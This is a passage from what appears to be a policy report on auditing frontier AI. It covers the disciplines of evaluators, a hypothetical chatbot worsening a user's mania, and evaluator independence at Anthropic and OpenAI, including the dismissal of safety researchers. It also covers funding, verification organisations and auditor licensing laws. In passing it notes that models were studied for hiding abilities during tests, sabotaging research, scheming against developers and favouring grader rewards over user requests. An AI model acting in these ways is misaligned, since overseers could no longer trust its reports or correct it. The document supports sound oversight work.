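| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 2020 to early 2025 | Employers | 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses such as medicine, finance and persuasion |
| Reuel and colleagues | 186 developers' release reports and 248 later sources, mostly by third parties | Developers and third parties | Average detail of 0.77 out of 3 for developers and 2.64 for third parties |
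| Houssard | About 9,250 papers with published code | Employers | Narrower topics when at least one author was from industry (shown in charts, without a stated effect size) |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, mainly compared for 2018–2022 | Funding | Median of 86 citations with industry funding, 44 with other funding and 10 with none |

The most striking differences, in citation figures, are weak evidence about the choice of problems, because companies may fund researchers who were already successful, and they publish widely used software that other researchers then cite. The differences in topics are much smaller. In industry-funded papers, 77% of references went to the ten fields those papers cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded ones. Industry-funded papers also cited one another about two percentage points more than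 average, but the other two groups favoured papers from their own group more strongly. Gnewuch and Ruas identify funding from acknowledgements, so a paper by company employees with no grant to mention could count as unfunded.

Houssard found that teams with authors from both universities and industry chose topics much as purely industrial teams did. Companies may have steered their academic partners, but the finding is equally consistent with companies choosing partners who already worked on topics the companies cared about.

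Some evidence suggests that incentives matter more than training. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. The companies had measured these costs before, so a loss of skill is unlikely to explain the drop. One interviewee from a developer said the environment had become "a touchy subject". Another said that developers often run evaluations only when they help to sell the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulation. The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 is probably overstated, however, because the researchers found third-party work by searching for each harm and kept only peer-reviewed papers. Such a search will rarely find a third party that ignored the harm.

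The comparison by Strauss and colleagues gives more support to the idea that training matters. Both groups paid notably little attention to high-stakes uses, and the difference of two percentage points between companies and universities could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Many of these researchers presumably had similar training in computer science, which could explain this. They may also have lacked data, since companies seldom let outsiders see how people use their products. The study can't separate these explanations.

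### What each side thinks the other would miss

Social scientists and civil-society researchers argue that many harms arise between a person and a system, so nobody can find them by studying the system alone. Explainable AI, which tries to make models give reasons for their answers, is a good precedent. Engineers developed its methods on the assumption that explanations would help people make better decisions. Bo and colleagues recount that when researchers tested this on people, they found that explanations could make users rely too much on a model and make worse decisions. More work on the explanations would not have exposed the mistaken assumption, which was about how people would respond to them.

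A model can also do well on average but badly for one group, such as speakers of a particular language. Testers may disagree about what counts as harm, and *STAR* (2024) cites evidence that race, gender and region influence their judgements. Settling these disagreements by majority vote removes the minority's objections from the data. Testers' backgrounds therefore matter as well as their disciplines, since sociologists from the same city might miss the same harms.

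Technical evaluators can reply that there are no victims to interview when a catastrophe hasn't happened yet. To find out whether a model hides an ability during tests, or sabotages the research it carries out, evaluators need to examine its behaviour under skilled elicitation, its records and its activations. Interviews with users would not have exposed the doctored answers in the manipulation experiment by Goyal and colleagues. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) accepts that technical teams are best placed to investigate a model's vulnerabilities, but recommends including people from other functions too.

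Those who favor technical expertise also argue that studying users takes too long. Evaluators often get a few weeks before a release, but a careful study of users can take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model. If the worst outcome is irreversible, evidence of harm to people would come too late to prevent it.

Both sides seem right about the harms they know best. They disagree mostly about how to divide a small supply of people and money, which should depend on the claim under audit. Even a team with excellent engineers needs a survey researcher to check whether a companion chatbot is safe for lonely teenagers, but it probably doesn't need one to check whether a model could help to sabotage its developer.

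### A chatbot and a user who is becoming ill

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder is slipping into mania. Late at night she tells a chatbot that she has seen a pattern in share prices that everyone else has missed, and that she will invest her savings based on it. An auditor has to decide whether the chatbot makes illnesses like hers worse.

A machine-learning engineer would probably have another AI play the user in several thousand conversations and count how often the chatbot endorses the plan. If that happens more often after 50 turns than after five, the engineer can look for a cause, such as safety training that weakens in long conversations or a memory feature that keeps feeding the user's belief back to her. The engineer can finish this test before the product is released and repeat it for every new version. The test measures what the chatbot writes, but it can't show whether anybody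 becomes more ill.

A clinician reading the same transcripts might notice that the woman mentions sleeping three hours a night all week and feeling wonderful, which are warning signs of mania. A program that scores only the chatbot's response to the investment plan would miss them. The chatbot could decline to endorse the plan and still do harm by keeping her talking until four in the morning. The clinician would test whether it recognizes the signs, encourages her to sleep and contact her doctor, and avoids a confrontation that makes her leave. Talking to patients and their families could also reveal problems that nobody had thought to simulate. But patients who reach a clinic are not typical users, so the clinician can't estimate from them how common the harm is.

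The survey researcher would follow a sample of people with the disorder for several months, recording their sleep, mood and use of the chatbot. Even if heavy users got worse, mania might be causing the heavy use rather than the reverse. To find out which, the researcher could randomly assign consenting participants to the current chatbot or a more cautious version, with clinicians on call.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 1% of participants would have a manic episode in a given month with the cautious version and 1.5% with the current one (both figures are invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the trial would need about 7,700 people in each group. With 500 in each, the expected result would be five episodes against seven or eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so even a respectable-looking study could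 miss a 50% increase in a serious illness.

The three could also reach conflicting results. The developer might cut endorsements from 5% of conversations to 1% and declare the problem solved, while the trial finds as many episodes as before. Most likely, the developer would have counted the wrong thing. To avoid this, the clinician could first define a harmful reply, the engineer could measure how often the chatbot gives one, and the survey researcher could check whether people do better when it gives fewer.

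### Do mixed teams find more problems?

No published experiment seems to have given a frontier model to both mixed-discipline and single-discipline teams and counted the problems each found. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) argues that a team's composition shapes its results, and describes organisers who give broad instructions, hoping that a varied group will explore varied risks. The paper doesn't test whether this happens. The mixed teams in Houssard's study were cited more than others, but they were mixed by employer, not discipline, and covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic teams.

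A fair test of whether mixing disciplines helps would need teams of equal size. In the sabotage study described earlier, pooling several auditors' best answers helped a great deal without any deliberate mixing of disciplines. An engineer who is joined by a clinician and a survey researcher might likewise do better just because the team is larger. The test should compare that team with three engineers who have the same access and the same number of hours.

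The choice of faults would also affect the result. The engineers would probably win if the experimenters planted only backdoors, but the mixed team would have a better chance if they planted harms that build up over long conversations. The experimenters could instead use a chatbot already on the market and ask an independent panel which of the reported problems were real and serious, but they would then have to choose the panel's disciplines.

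## Can checkers be independent of the companies?

Most checkers, whatever their discipline, need something from the companies they check, sometimes a fee but more often access to models and staff. Either can create a conflict of interest, a reason to prefer one conclusion regardless of the evidence. Every kind of auditing has such conflicts, but they are especially hard to avoid in frontier AI because there are few evaluators and even fewer developers.

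### Dependence in a small field

An evaluator of frontier AI depends more on each developer than an accounting firm with a thousand clients depends on any one of them. If the evaluator studies five developers and one stops giving it access, it loses a fifth of what it studies, even if it has never charged a fee. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, warns in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know they have to give something in return for their privileged access.

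The investigators of the Hugging Face breach say this pressure affected their drafting. After comments from OpenAI, they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, though they say the edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Some of those changes probably improved the report, but readers can't judge the changes of emphasis because they haven't seen the earlier draft.

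Personal and career ties also create dependence. Evaluation organizations recruit from developers and lose staff to them, so an evaluator may be questioning a former colleague, or a manager who could offer them a much better-paid job next year. Someone who trusts a friend at the company may ask fewer follow-up questions without noticing.

Organisations can have similar ties. Apollo Research and OpenAI had worked together on several studies before Apollo began assessing OpenAI's models in November, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One study tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Apollo could therefore end up judging methods it had helped to refine. But working together does not always produce flattering findings. Another of the joint studies found that as training progressed, models could increasingly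 favour whatever the grader rewarded over what users had asked for.

Rules work best on ties that leave a record. They can ban evaluators from owning shares in a company they assess, accepting fees that depend on the result, or selling the company other services. They can also forbid contracts that let the company block a report.

Requiring evaluators to wait two years before joining a company they had assessed would put off young researchers who want to keep that option, and the field already struggles to recruit. Past jobs and friendships can't be undone, so a rule can only require evaluators to disclose them and let someone else make the final decision. Evaluators would still want to be invited back as long as the company could refuse them, so removing that incentive would take a law or a long, binding contract.

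### The pledges and the letter

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators and committed the company to admitting them. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

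OpenAI published principles for outside assessors later that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles include giving the company time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is normal for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. It is harder to justify if an assessor finds that a company broke its own policy, because the company could change its practice before publication and then present the problem as solved.

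In between, evaluators and researchers set out what they wanted in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It had more than 100 signatories on 18 September and more than 200 by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Vals AI. They asked for five things:

1. **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. No payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluator should have full editorial control.
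2. **Several evaluators.** Each developer should admit organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be quick and limited to purposes such as protecting trade secrets, privacy and security.
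4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from vindictive lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and be able to talk to staff one to one.

The first condition allows a developer to pay its evaluator, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. It has no specific rules on individual evaluators' shares, friendships or future jobs, only a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts. Many signatories work for organisations that would benefit from better access and secure funding, so the letter is partly a negotiating position. But some are academics with less to gain, and all the signatories describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider public transparency.

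### The dispute over publication

The companies were less generous in private negotiations than in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

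Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports. Reuters's sources were anonymous, but it had also seen an evaluation contract that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Similarly, the companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

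Companies have good reason to guard their training methods, because the details that evaluators need to judge whether a method is dangerous may also help a competitor copy it. One proposed safeguard was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the ban covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between them, and if it covered individuals, METR would need two separate teams. The ban would protect secrets, but in such a small field it would also make each evaluator more dependent on one company.

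Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, two days after Reuters published its report. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily contact is similar, but Anthropic has more power over METR than a bank has over its examiners, whom it can't dismiss after a bad report.

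Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, and METR is the only one so far in the top tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio better access and publication rights after this review. A company may reasonably want to see how a newcomer handles secrets. But this means SecureBio has the strongest reason to please Anthropic during a review that Anthropic can stop it from publishing.

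OpenAI's agreements followed in November. Its terms for Apollo Research and for Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave, are much tighter than Anthropic's terms for METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts |
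| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff on an approved list, and others on request | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Possible redactions | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other terms on publication | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No public results about internal-only models |

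All three evaluators can tell readers when redactions affected their work, so readers should at least learn that something is missing. Apollo can also say when OpenAI has declined to confirm what an employee said. Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard failed, and no document proves it, OpenAI can keep the failure out of the report by declining to confirm it.

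The last restriction on Transluce is more serious, because it could not publish a finding like the one at Anthropic, where the scores of unreleased models ruled out a reassuring explanation of the company's progress. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will know more than the public, so outsiders will have to trust it to act. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans to publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

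Critics said OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can approve who works on some of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses, but Transluce itself confirms that OpenAI approves its embedded staff. OpenAI says that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

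Mowshowitz's more important criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also thinks the work of the fourth assessor, Goodfire, resembles contract work, since it is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers debug models. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

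### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni had worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to Balesni's account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he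 had leaked company secrets. He denies this and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. Wang said the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that working closely with outsiders could get them fired.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said an investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. They said the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and declined to discuss the details.

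The accounts overlap more than they first appear to. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, though OpenAI said the misconduct went further. The main dispute is whether they broke the rules or the rules were a pretext. Neither side has published evidence that would settle it. OpenAI may have legal reasons for its silence, and the employees can't easily disprove an accusation nobody has spelled out.

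The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI included METR among the four assessors it signed up in November. The three still criticised the terms, and Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Apollo's approved list makes the rules clearer for the employees on it, but anyone else who approaches an assessor has less protection, because the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

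Scarce skills can also protect employees who disagree with their company. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers whose skills are so rare that they can openly challenge executives, and who say they helped push OpenAI to support new AI laws. But this protection evidently has limits, since three well-known safety researchers lost their jobs on the same day.

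### Who should pay?

An evaluator can take money from the developer, a shared fund or a government, or refuse payment and rely on donations.

| Source of money | Example | Pressure it removes | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business Faculty does the work | None, although the fee need not depend on the findings | Fear of losing the contract |
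| A pooled fund | A proposal that companies and governments pay into one fund | The direct payment from a company to its own evaluator | Contributors may withdraw or influence the fund's managers |
| Government | The EU's AI Office pays METR for technical help | The company's control over fees | Political pressure and budget cuts |
| No payment for the assessment | METR and Transluce at OpenAI | The company's control over fees | The need for access, and for donors |

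Direct payment by the developer is the quickest funding to arrange. Anthropic cited the urgency of the work as its reason for funding Accenture directly, but its September announcement said that in the long term money should come from pooled or government sources. The two companies also already ran a joint business group under a partnership dating from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. This appears to conflict with the open letter's condition on other significant business, and would do so even if Accenture worked for free. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says Anthropic's evaluators must be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it. Accenture can't meet that description while Anthropic pays it, so the requirement presumably doesn't apply to every evaluator.

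Evaluators who refuse payment from a company can still depend on it. OpenAI covers the cost of Transluce's computing, as it did for the Hugging Face investigators. This support is less worrying than cash because it can only be used for the assessment, but the company can still cut it off. Unpaid work also depends on donors, who may hold shares in the companies or have their own views about AI, and it favours evaluators with enough money to work for free.

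Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund. The sums would be small for the companies. If a deep audit of one developer cost $5 million a year, auditing five would cost $25 million. Contributions would have to be compulsory, or a company could leave after a bad report. The fund would also need to choose the evaluators, because a developer that could pick its own would keep most of its influence.

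Public funding could work in much the same way, and a government can give evaluators legal powers that a private fund can't. But a government that wants its own AI industry to win may not welcome bad news about it, and public bodies struggle to match the salaries skilled evaluators can earn elsewhere. A compulsory levy, managed at some distance from ministers and companies, looks like the best of these options, but it would do little for independence unless evaluators also had a right to access the companies' systems.

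### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to judge how safe the securities were. A bank that didn't like one agency's opinion could go to another. Agencies gave the top rating to many securities that later proved far riskier than that rating implied.

Critics see the same danger in proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs). A government would license these private bodies to check whether developers meet its safety standards. In a version promoted by the policy non-profit Fathom, developers could choose to take part in return for some protection from lawsuits. The policy analyst Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that such verifiers would compete to be fast and cheap, and would do only the minimum the government required.

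Shopping around for a verifier can produce bad results even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each of three verifiers has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe system, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer can try all three and publish only the best result, the chance of a wrong pass rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Requiring developers to disclose every assessment they commission would prevent much of this.

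The comparison fits IVOs better than it fits today's evaluators. A rating was valuable because investors relied on it when buying securities, and a verifier's pass would be valuable because it would limit a developer's liability. No developer currently needs METR's approval to sell a model, and METR charges nothing, so developers have less reason to shop for a more lenient evaluator. The pressure on METR comes instead from its reliance on developers for access.

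In other ways, AI verifiers might do worse than the rating agencies. They would have only a few developers as customers, so losing one would hurt more. A commenter on Scholl's article added that the agencies could examine all the loans, while nobody can yet read everything that happens inside a model.

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, acknowledged to CNBC that depending on developers for revenue could lead evaluators to "start rubber-stamping stuff". He proposes government oversight, under which a verifier that failed to deliver the required safety could lose its licence and with it the whole business. Scholl replies that governments had certified the rating agencies too, and that the penalties came about a decade late and never threatened the firms' survival. He adds that an earlier version of the idea, by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic,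 would at least have let a verifier penalise a developer without giving up its own income.

Judging verifiers by outcomes is also difficult when serious incidents are rare. Suppose systems approved by a careful verifier each have a 1% chance of a serious incident per year, and those approved by a lax one have a 2% chance. If each verifier oversees five systems for five years, the careful one has a 78% chance of seeing no serious incidents, and the lax one has a 60% chance. A government that relied on incidents to judge the verifiers would usually be unable to tell them apart.

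Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. Some competition could remain if a regulator planted known faults in test models and gave more assignments to the verifiers that found the most. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. These additions give supporters of IVOs a reasonable answer to the comparison, but licensing alone would be a weak answer.

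### Former employees as auditors

A former employee knows which records exist, which tests the company tends to skip and who will give a straight answer. This knowledge could have saved time in the Hugging Face investigation, where the investigators found out for themselves that their first set of transcripts was incomplete. Someone who had worked with those records might have known on the first day what to ask for.

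The case for excluding former employees is strongest when they still own shares in the company. An unfavorable report could cost them a lot of money, and putting the shares in a trust doesn't help if they know what the trust holds. Auditing a competitor may create the opposite problem, since a former OpenAI employee with OpenAI shares could gain from a damaging report on Anthropic. People who left on bad terms may be too harsh, and a company could use their history to dismiss accurate findings. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent former employees who know where a problem is from explaining why they are looking there.

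Cooling-off periods weaken some of these ties. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols for outside assessors. A longer wait gives friendships and loyalties more time to fade, but the former employee's knowledge of the company's systems also goes out of date. After two or three years, they may have little advantage over a capable outsider.

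Banning all former employees from audits would therefore do more harm than good in a field this small. Those who have sold their shares could join an audit, advise on where to look and help interpret the answers, provided they don't assess their own past work. Someone who never worked for the company should lead the audit and decide its conclusions. Former employees who can't yet sell their shares could still brief the auditors as witnesses before the work begins, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements.

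## Who decides who is qualified to audit?

Nobody needs a licence to audit a frontier AI system. A developer that wants an outside check picks someone it trusts, and readers of the audit report have to work out whether the auditor was competent and free of conflicts. Lawmakers in California, Illinois and the European Union have begun to set conditions for auditors, but most of their rules require auditors to be competent without providing a way to test it.

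| Rule | Who must undergo an audit | Who may carry it out | Expertise and independence | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | Auditors on a state register | A team with the necessary skills between them, and no interest likely to impair their judgement | Register by 1 December 2027; ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029 |
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Organisations that apply for a state credential | "Sufficient technical expertise"; no operational dependence on the developer | Criteria by 1 May 2027 |
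| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent third party that the developer hires | Demonstrated competence, including in frontier AI safety; checks for conflicts of interest | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No general duty, but the European Commission may evaluate a model | The Commission, experts it appoints, and outside evaluators under the code | Expertise in AI and independence from AI providers | Commission's powers from 2 August 2026 |
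| White House accord | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor | Nothing legally binding | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### California's register and its voluntary credential

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two Californian laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes them as two tiers. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Critics have compared bodies of this kind to credit-rating agencies.

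The first law requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary to competently perform the audit" (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Applying the requirement to the whole team suits a field in which nobody has every skill. But applicants don't have to prove any of this to register. They mainly have to provide contact details, a list of any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a written procedure that names the standards they use and the basis for any claims about accuracy. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

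The register is more useful for catching a bad auditor afterwards. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, and their reports must describe what they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. The law also forbids them to stop their employees from reporting misconduct. This may be its most valuable protection, since junior team members are often the ones who know that an audit was superficial.

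The independence rules became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law stops them from seeking or negotiating for such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could accept an offer the day after it ends. The law does make former employees of the company wait 12 months before they can work on an audit of anything they had material responsibility for.

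Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants and accounting firms count as meeting the law's rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards also require competence, so a conscientious firm would hire people who understand language models or turn the work down. If a firm did neither, the state's accountancy board would investigate, but there is no reason to expect the board to recognise weak elicitation.

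AB 1405 applies only to audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A group that tests a model just to find out what it can do, as METR often does, appears not to need registration.

For the higher tier, the state must consider whether an applicant is "employing or otherwise engaging personnel with sufficient technical expertise", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). "Sufficient" will remain largely undefined until the Government Operations Agency publishes its criteria. The law gave the agency until January 2028, and State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the deadline forward by eight months. An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write both minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Instead of creating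 a commission, the final law requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

An IVO may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on the results. Developers don't have to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. The main incentive is a clause that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim in a lawsuit that a model caused harm. Having passed an audit could therefore help a developer in court, and it might help about as much whether the auditor had been strict or lenient.

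### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the revenue threshold as $500 million in the preceding year. New York and California have similar frontier AI laws, but neither requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

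Each year the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and check whether it has met its duties under the Act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) paraphrases the Act as requiring the auditor to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to a particular rulebook, but frontier AI doesn't have one yet. An auditor could follow the accountants' rules on planning and evidence and still have no guidance on how many times to have a model attempt a dangerous task before concluding that it can't do it.

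The penalties may not be large enough to matter much on their own. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, they are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of moderate depth costs at least $1 million, so a developer might save little or nothing by skipping it and paying the fine. The threat to its reputation is probably a stronger incentive, particularly because the Act also requires the developer to publish the auditor's findings in some form.

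### Europe relies more on officials

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for large-scale risks. It doesn't require a private audit, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, through its AI Office, or appoint independent experts to do so. Those experts must meet the same conditions as members of the Act's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. They need scientific or technical expertise in AI and must be independent of every AI provider. This independence requirement is stricter than the American rules, which mainly cover ties to the company under audit. It could exclude a former OpenAI employee who still owns shares in the company, even from evaluating another company's model.

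The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Signatories agree to use "adequately qualified" outside evaluators for their riskiest models. The code comes closest to defining "qualified". Its examples for members of evaluation teams include a doctorate or equivalent research or engineering experience, having designed a widely used test for the risk in question, and three years of applied work in a relevant field. These are still credentials and don't prove skill, but an outsider can check them.

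A developer that has signed the code can go ahead without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it also means a company can gain from searching half-heartedly.

### No federal law yet

The United States has no federal law on who may audit a frontier developer. The White House accord, which is voluntary and not enforceable in court, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each of the six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

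The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the bill, and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called in September for a committee vote on it. The bill had not become law by then. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

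### What California's advisers want next

Newsom's executive order also required officials to consult national experts and recommend stronger laws by 16 November 2026. They met the deadline with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that recommends making California's voluntary scheme compulsory. The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The IVOs would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators would then know what a company had removed from the public version.

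CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. Experts also suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to companies to protect the auditors' independence.

Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts, had helped develop an early version of the IVO idea, so the group's support for it is not surprising. The report covers only catastrophic risks, not harms such as discrimination and damage to children's mental health. Its co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors will make other harms easier to check too. It could, depending on the licensing criteria. If these reward experience with cyberattacks and biological weapons, a clinician who knows how chatbots affect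 people with bipolar disorder may struggle to qualify.

None of the recommendations has legal force. Legislators can propose new bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he didn't mention licensing auditors in his quoted statement.

### The certificates that already exist

A regulator in a hurry could rely on existing credentials. The most relevant international standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It belongs to a chain of checks that works as follows:

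1. A company sets up a system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and risk assessments, following another standard called ISO/IEC 42001.
2. A certification body audits that system and issues a certificate.
3. A national accreditation body decides whether the certification body is competent. ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what the certification body and its auditors need to know and do.

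Accreditation of this kind establishes who checks the auditors, but for a different kind of audit, one that assesses whether a company has a sound process for finding and handling risks. A company can be certified without anyone outside it having tried to get a dangerous answer from a model, or knowing how to. Anthropic has had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since early 2025, but METR still needed to examine its claims about acceleration in 2026.

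ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit to individuals who already hold a recognised auditing qualification. The multiple-choice exam covers governance and risk, how organisations run AI systems, and audit tools and techniques. Someone who passes has probably learned to ask sensible questions about a company's controls, which is useful on a frontier audit. But a multiple-choice exam can't show whether a candidate could elicit a model's hidden ability or notice that a set of transcripts is incomplete.

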